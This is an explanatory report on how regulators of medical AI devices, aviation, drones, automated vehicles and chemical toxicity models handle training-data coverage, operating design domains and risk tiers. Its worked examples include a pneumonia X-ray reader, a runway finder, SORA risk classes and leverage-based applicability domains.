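Suppose one AI X-ray reader misses 5% of pneumonia cases and another misses 25% because its training images came from different machines. Setting the probability of failure to 1 treats both as certain to fail, so the remaining risk depends on what happens after a failure, such as whether a radiologist also examines the image. This cautious assumption prevents a maker from claiming that a product is low-risk based on a doubtful error rate. But it also makes the two readers look equally risky, although one misses five times as many cases.

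The FDA's latest proposal for rating risk also has two dimensions. It appears in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which the FDA (2026) opened for comment in August 2026. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the dimensions are the activity the software performs and the consequence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes them as how independently a device acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be. Neither dimension measures training or test coverage. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, supports the general approach but wants the FDA to refine it and use it to inform risk management and expectations about evidence.

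The proposal is at an early stage. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the proposal is neither draft nor final guidance and poses 26 questions. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with competing views. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, so there is also no existing product to learn from.

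### Representative data and drift

Training-data coverage matters more once reviewers examine a product's evidence. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that makers describe their training and test data, explain how well the data represent the intended patients and settings, and report performance for relevant groups. It also covers monitoring after sale for data drift, which is distribution shift that develops while a device is in use.

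The draft is not yet final. The FDA put it on a secondary list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency made it a top priority in October 2026 for the following twelve months. Even a final version would contain only recommendations, because FDA guidance is not legally binding.

In April 2026, IMDRF described coverage in more detail in a draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (N93), which is also not a regulation or official guidance. IMDRF recommends that the data for training, tuning and validation represent the full range of cases the model should encounter in clinical use. This range includes patient demographics, people with and without the disease, the sites that collect the data, and the equipment and its settings.

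IMDRF also lists as risks out-of-distribution inputs, data drift, and poor performance when the context of use differs from the one in which the maker validated the product. If a maker cannot reasonably get representative data, IMDRF recommends that the maker tell users about the gap and reduce the risk, for example through extra local testing, cautious labels or additional evidence linking the tested patients to the untested ones. The maker's duties therefore grow with the coverage gap, although they are only recommended.

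Severity has a separate role in N93. A maker decides whether measured performance is good enough mainly by considering how dangerous the condition is, whether other steps in the clinic would catch an error, and how autonomously the device acts. Severity therefore sets how accurate an X-ray reader needs to be, and coverage determines whether its test results reliably indicate its accuracy at a particular hospital.

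The maker is legally responsible for monitoring the software after sale, but it often depends on hospitals for the data. An unfamiliar machine might be obvious from the image files, but missed pneumonias are much harder to count because someone has to compare the software's output with later diagnoses and send the results back to the maker.

### Changes that a maker plans in advance

Retraining a model can close a coverage gap, but a significant change to a cleared device normally needs another submission unless a predetermined change control plan covers it. According to the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), such a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the original submission. The maker can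 then make these changes without a new submission for each one, provided the product keeps the same intended use.

The EU AI Act makes a similar allowance for changes foreseen in the original assessment. In both systems, a maker has to predict where its data will be inadequate, so it cannot plan for a difference that nobody has noticed. For example, a company that expects to sell to hospitals with a third make of X-ray machine can specify in advance how many images it will collect from that machine, how it will retrain the model, and how accurate the retrained model must be.

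Change control plans can also cover adaptation to individual hospitals. N93 distinguishes customisation, in which the maker chooses among settings it has already validated, from localisation, in which it retrains the model on local data. IMDRF suggests plans for both, where regulators allow them. Localisation can reduce a hospital's training gap, but it creates many versions of a product, and test results from one hospital's version may not apply to another's. IMDRF therefore recommends tracking every version and being able to return to an earlier one.

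A change control plan allows the maker to change the software but does not require it to do so whenever the patient population changes. Something else has to prompt a change, such as the maker's monitoring, complaints from hospitals or reports of harm.

### Off-label use

The label restricts the company that sells a device much more than the doctor who uses it. A company generally may not promote a device for off-label use, which means use outside the purpose or population the FDA reviewed. But the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act leaves health practitioners free to use any legally marketed device for any condition or disease within a legitimate relationship with a patient. Under the FDA's rules, a company's knowledge that doctors are using its device off-label does not by itself give the device a new intended use.

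There are good reasons for this freedom. Makers often have little commercial incentive to study children or people with rare diseases, and doctors may have no approved alternative for these patients. But the freedom is harder to defend for AI because it depends on doctors being able to judge whether a device suits a patient. A radiologist deciding whether to use an X-ray reader on a child usually can't see the training images, and the software may mark the child's X-ray with the same confidence as an adult's.

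If doctors are reasonably likely to use a 510(k) device for a purpose missing from its label, and this could cause harm, the FDA can require the label to include information about that use. In its guidance list for 2026, the agency described new guidance on such labeling limitations as under construction. A required warning doesn't stop a doctor from using the device for that purpose. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, deployers of a high-risk system must follow its instructions.

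### Is the evidence relevant to the actual use?

FDA guidance on a different kind of model contains a question that would also work well for coverage gaps. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023) covers simulations based on physics or biological mechanisms, such as one a company might use to show that an implant will not break inside the body. The guidance is consistent with V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) on verification and validation, but extends the approach to more kinds of evidence.

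Verification checks that the computer is solving the equations correctly, and validation compares the model's predictions with the real world. V&V 40 adds applicability, which is how relevant the validation evidence is to the model's context of use (its specific role in answering a question). Applicability covers whether the validation measured the quantities that matter in use and whether its conditions resemble those of use.

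*Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a presentation on the guidance by FDA scientist Pathmanathan, gives the example of testing whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst loads it is likely to encounter. Suppose engineers validate a simulation by measuring how far the device bends at half those loads. The simulation could match every measurement and still have weak support, because the engineers measured bending instead of fracture and did not check the predictions at full load.

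The FDA's procedure has nine steps. The maker first states the question, the context of use and the model risk, which is the possibility that the model will lead to a wrong decision and so to harm. It then chooses what evidence to collect and how rigorous each part should be. Higher risk calls for more rigour. A bench test, for example, might use anything from a single sample to a statistically meaningful number. The maker judges whether the planned evidence would be adequate, collects it, judges again using the actual results, and reports. The final judgement depends partly on engineering and clinical expertise, because no formula converts a difference in conditions into a loss of credibility.

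This guidance excludes machine-learning models. For hybrids, which combine physical equations with learned components, it covers only the part based on physical or biological principles. Much of it would fit learned models poorly anyway, since it deals with matters such as the numerical errors that arise when a computer solves equations. But applicability matters even more for learned models. Engineers have independent reasons to expect a law of physics to hold at a load they have not tested, but no comparable reason to expect a model trained to read adults' X-rays to work on infants'.

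A maker could apply the idea voluntarily. It would list every important difference between its test conditions and a hospital's, such as the machines, the ages of the patients and the mix of diseases, and then either justify relying on the existing evidence or collect more. In N93, IMDRF allows a similar judgement between countries, where it considers it appropriate in some cases to extend clinical evidence to another population if the patients, the disease and medical practice have similar documented characteristics.

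In January 2025, the FDA also issued draft guidance on AI that companies use to support regulatory decisions about drugs. It does cover machine learning, and it uses much of the same structure as V&V 40. The amount of scrutiny depends on model influence (how much the model's output counts compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious a wrong decision would be).

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours after each dose. The drug's developer now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could be monitored as outpatients. The model's output alone would determine how each participant is monitored, and a mistake could be fatal, so both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are high.

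Neither rating would change if the model's training data contained no one over 65. The company considers the relevance of the data later, when it plans how to show that the model is credible. V&V 40 rates model risk in much the same way, but it requires the assessor to consider applicability as a separate factor.

### One X-ray reader in new conditions

Suppose a company trains and tests its pneumonia-detection software on X-rays of adults from four American hospitals, all taken on machines from two manufacturers. The FDA clears the software through 510(k) as a class II device for use in adults. A fifth hospital with the same machines can then start using it without further review, even though models often perform worse at new hospitals.

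One of the original hospitals later buys a machine from a third manufacturer. If the label covers any digital X-ray machine that meets a technical standard, the hospital is still using the reader as intended and the software has not changed, so nothing triggers a new review. But IMDRF recognises in N93 that the model of scanner can significantly affect performance, and the Swiss mammography study found a large drop in detected cancers on one make of machine.

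If the label instead names only the two original makes, the hospital's radiologists may still use the reader with the new machine, but the company may not advertise it for that purpose. To add the machine to the label, the company has to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, the company needs a new 510(k), unless the FDA has already accepted a plan that covers the change. If not, the company can document its reasons and update the label without another submission.

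Naming particular machines on a label therefore creates a trigger that a broad label avoids. The special controls limit how broad a label can be by requiring test results for the intended imaging equipment. How well they work depends on how many kinds of machine FDA reviewers expect in the test data.

Next, a children's hospital begins using the reader. This use is off-label because the FDA cleared the reader only for adults. The hospital's doctors are allowed to use it this way, and the company does not need a new clearance just because it learns of the use. If the company wants to sell the reader for children, it will generally need a new 510(k) with evidence from children. If the FDA decides that use in children is a new intended use or raises different questions of safety, the company would instead need De Novo classification or premarket approval.

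IMDRF gives children as an example of a fragile population, so using the image reader on them might move it up from category II to III in IMDRF's grid. The higher category would reflect the greater harm an error could do, and would apply even if every training image had come from a child.

A gap can also open among patients the label already includes. Suppose one of the four original hospitals starts to receive many adults with lung scars from old tuberculosis, which were almost absent from the training and test images. The reader may flag the scars as pneumonia, or miss pneumonia beside them. These patients are adults, the machines are the same and nobody has altered the software, so their arrival triggers no new FDA review. The hospital could run the reader for a few weeks with its results hidden from the doctors, and compare them with confirmed diagnoses. IMDRF describes such silent testing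 in N93, but the FDA does not generally require hospitals to do it.

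## How do aviation and driving rules use operating conditions?

Aviation and driving regulators ask for a much fuller description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work than a medical software label gives, which may name a patient group and some equipment. They also often forbid using the system outside those conditions, while doctors can still use medical software outside its label. The description also determines what the test data must contain, but it seldom determines the risk tier. In aviation, the tier depends on how much authority the system has and how bad a failure would be.

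### Authority and severity in aviation

EASA set out its approach in Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is a preview of future rules and is not binding, but companies can already use it to prepare an application. It has two tier triggers. One is the AI level, with which EASA describes how a person and a system share authority:

| AI level | Who decides and acts |
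|---|---|
| 1A | A person decides and acts, with the system improving the information they have |
| 1B | A person decides and acts, with the system helping to choose between options |
| 2A | The system carries out tasks in a fixed division of labour, and a person can override it at any time |
| 2B | The system and a person share a goal and can reassign tasks as they go, and the person can still override it |
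| 3A | The system decides and acts, with a person safeguarding it remotely |
| 3B | The system decides and acts with nobody supervising |

At Level 2B, for example, a system might manage an aircraft's speed during a descent while the pilot controls its attitude. EASA's (2026) paper for a meeting of Asia-Pacific regulators also lists a Level 0, for software that analyses information in the background with no link to a decision.

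The other trigger is the assurance level, which depends on how severe a failure would be. For aircraft equipment, the scale runs from A, where failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). Air traffic control has a similar scale. Developers have more objectives to meet at a higher assurance level, and a higher AI level can also add objectives.

Suppose a company builds a system that finds the runway in a camera image and guides the pilot towards it. The system's AI level depends on whether the pilot or the system flies the approach. Its assurance level depends on what would happen if the system pointed to the wrong place. Both levels would be the same if the company had trained the system on images from four airports instead of four hundred.

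Operating conditions can still affect the assurance level indirectly, because EASA lets applicants account for operational limits in the safety assessment. If the company restricts the system to clear daylight, the pilot can see the runway and is likely to notice a wrong reading, so the same failure may count as major instead of hazardous. A company can lower the assurance level by narrowing the conditions of use, but not by collecting more data for the same conditions.

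### From the aircraft's conditions to the network's inputs

EASA uses "operational domain" (OD) for the operating conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of the component that contains the learned model. This can cause confusion because carmakers use "ODD" for the whole system (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*).

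The applicant first describes who will use the system, for which tasks and in what scenarios, including some in which it is not working properly. The applicant then defines the OD, which for the runway finder would include the airports, weather, time of day and angle of approach. EASA also expects the applicant to record how these conditions depend on one another. For example, the steepest approach the system has to handle might depend on the airport.

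These conditions are too coarse for choosing training images. "Daylight", for example, gives little indication of how bright a picture will be or whether the sun will be shining into the lens. The ODD therefore breaks the OD down into more detailed parameters, such as image brightness, glare and the runway's apparent size, and the applicant has to trace each one back to the OD where possible. Werner and colleagues add that the ODD should specify distributions as well as ranges. A distribution shows how common dim images should be, not just that they can occur.

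The developer then uses the ODD to check the data. Data are complete if they cover every part of the ODD, and representative if they contain conditions in suitable proportions. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into boxes to assess how dense the data are and how stable the model is. After approval, the ODD still serves as the reference for monitoring the system's inputs.

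Coverage of operating conditions partly replaces an older check that does not work for neural networks. Testers of ordinary aviation software measure how much of the program their tests have exercised, because an untested branch could contain a fault. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron in a network to some degree. A single test case, such as one photograph of a runway at noon, can therefore reach 100% on this measure.

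In EASA's scheme, then, training and test coverage create duties within a tier. These duties are more demanding than the EU AI Act's requirement for "sufficiently representative" data, because the applicant must first say what the data should represent. But EASA doesn't prescribe a method for writing an ODD. Werner and colleagues developed one and applied it to a collision-avoidance system, producing a more detailed ODD than others that engineers had written for the same use. Detail matters because a coarser ODD has fewer conditions for the data to cover, so the same dataset can score higher against it.

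### Can testing cover a whole ODD?

EASA also wants evidence that a model will perform well on inputs it has not seen, including a numerical bound on how much worse it could do on them. Bounds from statistical theory are usually too loose for large networks, as the Ben-David bound was for product reviews. And when the range of inputs is large, no test set can cover every possible input.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in one special case. Developers of new collision-avoidance systems have already calculated the best advice for a vast number of encounters between two aircraft. The resulting table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but current flight computers have about half a gigabyte. A neural network can store most of the information in much less space, but it gives some wrong answers.

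A Safety Net corrects those answers. Engineers run the network on every encounter in the table and use a small separate table to store the correct advice for each one it gets wrong. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if the encounter isn't there. In the tests, the networks were right for 99.65% of encounters in a system that advises turns and 97.77% in one that advises climbs or descents. With the stored corrections, both systems gave the right advice for every encounter in their tables.

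This is complete test coverage in the strictest sense, but it requires a finite list of inputs with known answers. Real encounters fall between the listed ones, so the system rounds each to the nearest entry, and the guarantee does not cover the rounding. The tables were also simplified. In the turning system, both aircraft always flew at 200 feet per second, whereas industry standards cover speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Covering the full range of conditions in similar detail would increase the entries in each part of the table from 53,792 to about 1.2 billion.

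This method would not work for the runway finder, because nobody can list every image its camera might take. For most systems that interpret the outside world, a developer can only sample the ODD and argue that the gaps between samples are small enough.

### Why EASA limits learned components to less critical functions

In Issue 02, EASA said it would at first accept no learned component at assurance level A or B. It said operators had little experience with the new guidance, and there were not yet accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It would accept only level D for models that learn from unlabelled examples, where methods are even less mature. The paper covers only models that stop learning before approval.

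This cap limits use. Severity determines which functions it excludes, but the regulator excludes them because evidence is missing, including evidence that performance will carry over to unfamiliar inputs. The FDA puts new types of device in class III by default for a similar reason. In both cases the regulator is responding to what nobody knows about a whole technology or type of product, so a company with unusually good data gets no exemption.

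The cap is easier to justify for the runway finder than for a Safety Net. A missed runway could cause a crash, and the company cannot test every image. Wrong advice from a collision-avoidance system could be just as catastrophic, but engineers can check all of a Safety Net's listed inputs. A cap based on how completely a developer could test a component would treat the two differently. EASA's broader rule is simpler to apply and avoids relying on a new kind of proof for the functions where a mistake would be worst. Christensen and colleagues report that other researchers have fitted learned components into conventional approval processes up to level C, including a system that reads runway signs.

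EASA has since moved from guidance towards binding rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications to bring the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explained that systems would be classified by their level of authority and the requirements further adjusted for safety impact, so both triggers remain. The initial limit on criticality and the ban on learning in service also remain. Training, validation and test data would have to represent the operating conditions accurately.

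A second proposal would connect this framework to the existing rules for aircraft, airports and other parts of aviation. EASA was still working on this step in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, whose users may be remote or absent, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). It also splits the objective on unseen inputs in two. Christensen and colleagues explain that one part calls for a bound in advance, which theory still cannot provide for large networks, and the other calls for verification of the trained model.

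Proposed Issue 03 would also let a safety benefit lower the assurance level. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial guide to the opening chapters, describes a one-level reduction for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and no reduction would be available for the most catastrophic failures. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a provider cannot use its product's benefits to leave the high-risk tier. Coverage could matter indirectly, because a company would struggle to prove a benefit across conditions it had not tested, but good coverage alone would not qualify a system for the reduction.

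The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working from individual projects instead of a general framework. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one of the first, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose this function partly because it was at level D, with a pilot always deciding whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the ODD, the training data and the test results, and the two agreed on what evidence would be enough. So the FAA also begins with functions whose failure would be less severe, and treats coverage as part of the evidence within a tier.

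### Does the drone risk method measure openness?

The EU's drone rules come closer to setting the oversight tier by operating environment. Simple flights, such as those below 120 metres and within the pilot's sight, need no individual approval. Riskier flights usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The standard method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed and EASA accepts as a means of compliance.

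SORA begins with a ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live or gather below. In version 2.5, a drone up to 3 metres across flying at up to 35 metres per second is in class 3 over land with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre. The same drone is in class 6 over a town with 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre, and in class 7 over a city with up to 50,000. The operator can lower the class with certain protections, such as a parachute that reduces the force of an impact.

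The operator then finds the air risk class, which reflects the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft and depends on things such as altitude, airspace type and nearby airports. A table combines the two classes into an overall level from I to VI, which determines how thoroughly the operator must show that the drone, its maintenance and its crew are safe. With the second-lowest air risk class and no protections, the drone in the example needs level II over the empty land and level V over the town, even though its software is the same in both places.

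SORA uses population density and airspace to assign tiers. Both measure exposure, which is how many people or aircraft a failing drone could hit. A drone that inspects the same city rooftops every day is therefore in a higher tier than one that searches remote mountains for a missing hiker. Yet the rooftop drone flies the same short route in a fairly closed environment, while the search drone may encounter gusts, unfamiliar terrain and poor light in combinations that nobody has listed.

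There is some overlap, since towns tend to contain more cranes, wires and sources of radio interference than open country. SORA also assigns its lowest ground risk classes to areas where the operator keeps everyone else out, but this closes the environment only to people. If the drone's camera software had been trained only on summer images, fencing off a snowy field would not reduce its coverage gap.

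SORA requires the operator to define the weather and similar conditions in which the drone can fly safely, and to keep to them. It also limits use to a planned volume of airspace, with stricter measures for keeping the drone inside if the neighbouring area is more crowded. None of these rules requires a comparison with the data used to train any learned component.

### Automation levels for cars

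SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. At Level 0 the driver does all the sustained steering and speed control. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is engaged. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when prompted, but a Level 4 system can bring the car to safety without help.

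Levels 1 to 4 apply within an ODD, which for a car might specify types of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day. A Level 5 system has no such limits and is designed to drive on any road in any conditions a reasonably skilled human driver could manage. It may still stop for a flood or a whiteout, as that driver would.

Levels 4 and 5 divide the work between person and machine in the same way and differ only in the range of conditions the system is designed for. No other classification in aviation or driving depends so directly on the breadth of the environment. But the distinction shows only whether those conditions are limited, not how wide the limits are. A shuttle that follows one loop around a university campus and a taxi that serves a whole city at night and in the rain can both be Level 4.

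SAE's levels also describe a system's design, and a maker assigns them according to what it intends the system to do. They don't measure safety or set a degree of oversight, although lawmakers often use them to decide which rules apply. A maker could call a system Level 5 in its plans even if the training data came from one sunny city. A regulator would have reason to refuse permission because the data was so narrow, but the level would stay the same.

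### Permission for stated conditions

Regulators use the ODD much more directly when they give permission. In much of the world, a new type of vehicle needs type approval, in which an authority checks an example against technical rules before the maker can sell the rest. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The original version, which took effect in 2021, allowed these systems only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

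These conditions make an environment more closed, because a motorway without pedestrians or oncoming traffic has far fewer possible situations than a city street. Like EASA's cap, the UN rule's restriction to such roads applies whatever evidence a particular maker has. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which relies less on a fixed list of roads and more on the maker's argument and evidence that its system is safe within its ODD.

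Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and cars that park themselves in predefined facilities. The maker declares the operational design domain (ODD), and the approval authority checks that the system can recognise its limits and respond safely. As adopted in 2022, the rules let each maker register only a small series, up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year for passenger cars. This quota limited exposure while regulators gained experience, and it did not depend on anyone's data.

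EU approval does not by itself give a vehicle the right to operate in a particular town, because member states still control local traffic and transport services. Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, the federal vehicle authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority then has to approve the area in which it will drive. Using the same vehicle in a second town therefore requires a new decision about that town's roads. The Dutch hiring tool, by contrast, could be used in Portugal without any comparable step if its maker had declared the whole EU as its market.

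The US federal government does not approve vehicles before they are sold. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the states decide whether driverless vehicles may use their roads. In California, a maker that wants to offer driverless vehicles to the public must describe the ODD in its permit application and certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. The maker generally needs the state's approval before adding areas, types of road or kinds of weather.

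All these driving rules use the ODD to limit use, and changing it can also trigger a re-review, as in California. This is stricter than the FDA's treatment of the pneumonia software, which doctors could use on children without anyone's approval. But the trigger depends on the maker asking for wider conditions. If a new kind of electric scooter becomes common in a city inside the approved area, the ODD on the permit may stay the same while the coverage gap grows.

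### What happens at the edge of the ODD

A limit on use is of little value unless the vehicle can detect when it is about to cross it. Some limits are easy to detect because the vehicle can compare its position with a map, read its speed and check the time. Conditions such as heavy rain, glare or fading lane markings are harder to detect because they impair the sensors the vehicle needs to recognize them.

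UN Regulation No. 157 distinguishes planned events, such as the exit where the motorway ends, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. For a planned event, the system must prompt the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop the car before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, it must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the problem. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must wait at least 10 seconds after the prompt before it starts slowing the car to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It can act sooner in an emergency or after a serious fault.

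At a constant 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and needs about another 160 metres to stop at the maximum rate. The system therefore needs more than half a kilometre of warning to complete an orderly handover before reaching the boundary. It can get that much warning of a motorway exit, but often not of a fog bank.

A Level 4 vehicle cannot count on a driver, so it has to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, typically by pulling over or stopping in its lane. This is not always safe. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped, but its software misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. The taxi was on a street where it was allowed to drive, so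 a rule that only kept it inside its ODD would not have prevented the injury.

Fallbacks can also fail when too many vehicles need them at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its vehicles could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and the outage produced more requests than the staff could answer quickly. A test of one car at one dark light would probably have missed this problem, which came from an unusual combination of familiar conditions.

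Railways are beginning to use the same approach. The 2025 German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004 defines an ODD for AI in rail and describes how to maintain one. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, report that one of its ten purposes is to help developers detect when a system is outside its expected conditions, which they closely relate to detecting data drift. They consider the steps after detection harder, because retraining the model can also mean revising the ODD, which is slow and expensive. The specification provides a limit on use and a basis for duties, but no risk tier. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, add that railways do not yet use AI in safety-critical functions.

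### Can makers be trusted to write their own ODD?

In nearly all these schemes, the company seeking approval also writes the ODD, so it can make its evidence look better. It could leave out conditions in which the system does badly, or describe conditions so loosely that almost any dataset appears to cover them. For example, "dry urban road in daylight" could describe an empty avenue or a street market.

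Leaving conditions out of the ODD is less of a problem if the regulator enforces the boundary. A maker that excludes snow gets a better test result but loses business because it cannot run its taxis when it snows. That loss no longer discourages narrow claims if the company can declare a narrow ODD for approval and then sell to customers who ignore it, as off-label use allows in medicine. California's requirement that vehicles be incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD therefore matters more than the description on the permit.

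In aviation the applicant also has less freedom than the objection assumes. EASA expects a learned component on an aircraft to work under the aircraft's operating and environmental conditions. If the aircraft can land in rain, the maker of the runway finder has to show that it works in rain or accept an explicit restriction on when pilots may use it. Under Germany's driving rules, the state authority approves the operating area and can refuse a street that the maker considers suitable.

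Loose descriptions are harder to deal with. EASA mainly handles them by requiring the more detailed ODD for the learned component, which must replace a word like "daylight" with measurable ranges of brightness and glare. In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA also suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for and whether the tests include abnormal conditions and edge cases. These questions can expose a vague boundary, but only if the reviewer knows the technology well enough to recognise one.

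Even an honest and detailed ODD can include only conditions that someone has thought of, so regulators try to find the missing ones by monitoring systems in use. EASA proposes continuous monitoring for falling performance and data drift. The EU's driving rules require makers to report serious safety problems, and the US road safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Crash reports reveal missing conditions only after a vehicle has encountered them on the road, so they are most useful when regulators can require a fleet-wide change before the same conditions occur again.

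## How do rules for chemicals, drug manufacturing and banking treat use beyond a model's data?

Chemical regulators compare each prediction with the data behind the model before relying on it. EU law lets a company replace a laboratory test with a computer prediction of toxicity only if the substance falls within the model's domain, which the model's makers derive from their data. Under draft EU rules for drug factories, how well a model's data cover its intended use mainly affects testing and monitoring. Bank supervisors focus on how much depends on a model, but the UK's supervisor also expects banks to consider unrepresentative data when they assign a model's risk tier. The EU AI Act and the main rules for medical devices, aircraft and cars do not consider unrepresentative data when assigning risk tiers.

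### The applicability domain of a toxicity model

Chemists call these models (Q)SARs, short for (quantitative) structure–activity relationships. Many turn a molecule's structure into numbers called descriptors, such as molecular weight, and use experimental results for other substances to estimate a property such as toxicity to fish.

In 2004 the OECD agreed on five principles for judging such models. As its *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) restates them, a model should have a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined applicability domain, suitable measures of how well it fits the data and predicts, and, if possible, an explanation in terms of chemical or biological mechanisms. The applicability domain is the range of chemical structures and property values within which the model predicts with a given reliability.

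REACH, the main EU chemicals law, bases its data requirements mainly on tonnage, a rough measure of exposure. A company must provide more data as the amount of a substance it makes or imports reaches 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Annex XI of REACH lets companies use model predictions instead of some tests. *COM guidance statement G11*, from the Committee on Mutagenicity, a British advisory body on chemicals that damage DNA, lists four conditions that the European Chemicals Agency recommends for such predictions. The model must be scientifically valid, the substance must fall within the model's applicability domain, the prediction must suit the regulatory purpose, and the company must document the prediction well.

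The domain condition limits a model's use substance by substance, so the same model can provide acceptable evidence about one solvent but not about another.

### Computing the domain

The simplest method checks whether a substance's descriptors fall within the ranges in the training data. Suppose a model learned to predict fish toxicity from the molecular weight and log *K* of 50 substances. Log *K* measures how much more readily a substance dissolves in a fatty liquid than in water. In the training data, molecular weight runs from 130 to 370 and log *K* from 1 to 5. Two new substances, A and B, both have a molecular weight of 340. A has a log *K* of 4.5 and B has a log *K* of 1.5, so both are inside the ranges.

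But suppose nearly all the heavy molecules in the training data dissolve much better in fat than in water, so that the correlation between weight and log *K* is 0.9. B is heavy and fairly soluble in water, a combination that the training data lack. Leverage, a measure from linear regression, can detect this:

*h* = *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x*

Here *X* is the table of training descriptors, with one row per substance and an extra column of ones, and *x* is the corresponding row for the new substance. With two descriptors, the formula becomes:

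*h* = 1/*n* + (*z*₁² − 2*r* *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *r*²))

Here *n* is the number of training substances, *r* is the correlation, and each *z* is a descriptor's distance from its training average in standard deviations. If weight averages 250 with a standard deviation of 60, and log *K* averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, then A is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, while B is 1.5 above on weight and 1.5 below on log *K*. Their leverages are about 0.07 and 0.94. A common cut-off is 3(*p* + 1)/*n*, where *p* is the number of descriptors. In this example it is 3(2 + 1)/50 = 0.18, so A is inside the domain and B is far outside it.

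Unlike most distance measures, leverage is directly related to prediction error. In a linear model, the variance of that error is *σ*²(1 + *h*), where *σ* is the ordinary scatter of results around the model. The typical error for B is therefore about a third larger than for A. This assumes that the linear relation still holds for heavy, water-soluble molecules, which is doubtful when the training data contain almost none.

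Leverage can also miss ways in which a substance differs from the training data. If the 50 substances formed two separate clusters, a new substance midway between them could have the lowest possible leverage, 1/50, even though none of the 50 resembled it. A substance containing a group of atoms found in none of the 50 could also have the same weight and log *K* as A, and therefore the same leverage.

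Modellers can deal with the second problem by checking whether the training data contain each fragment of the new molecule. This check matters most for models that search for fragments known to be harmful and predict no effect if they find none. The OECD points out that such a prediction may only mean that the model has no information about a fragment. If the prediction is wrong, the model has missed a hazard, which is usually worse than an unnecessary test.

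### How consistently do chemists apply it?

Italy's national health institute and the European Chemicals Agency led work on the 2023 framework, which involved more than 40 experts. Regulators had learned that a valid model could still produce unacceptable predictions, so the framework adds principles for assessing each prediction. The assessor checks the input, the applicability domain, the reliability of the prediction and its fitness for the regulatory purpose.

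If a substance is clearly outside the model's domain, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction. An exception might be justified if testing is technically impossible and the regulator still needs a number. For borderline substances, the decision depends on the reliability check, in which the assessor looks at how sparse the training data are around the substance and how accurately the model predicts similar substances, preferably ones it wasn't trained on.

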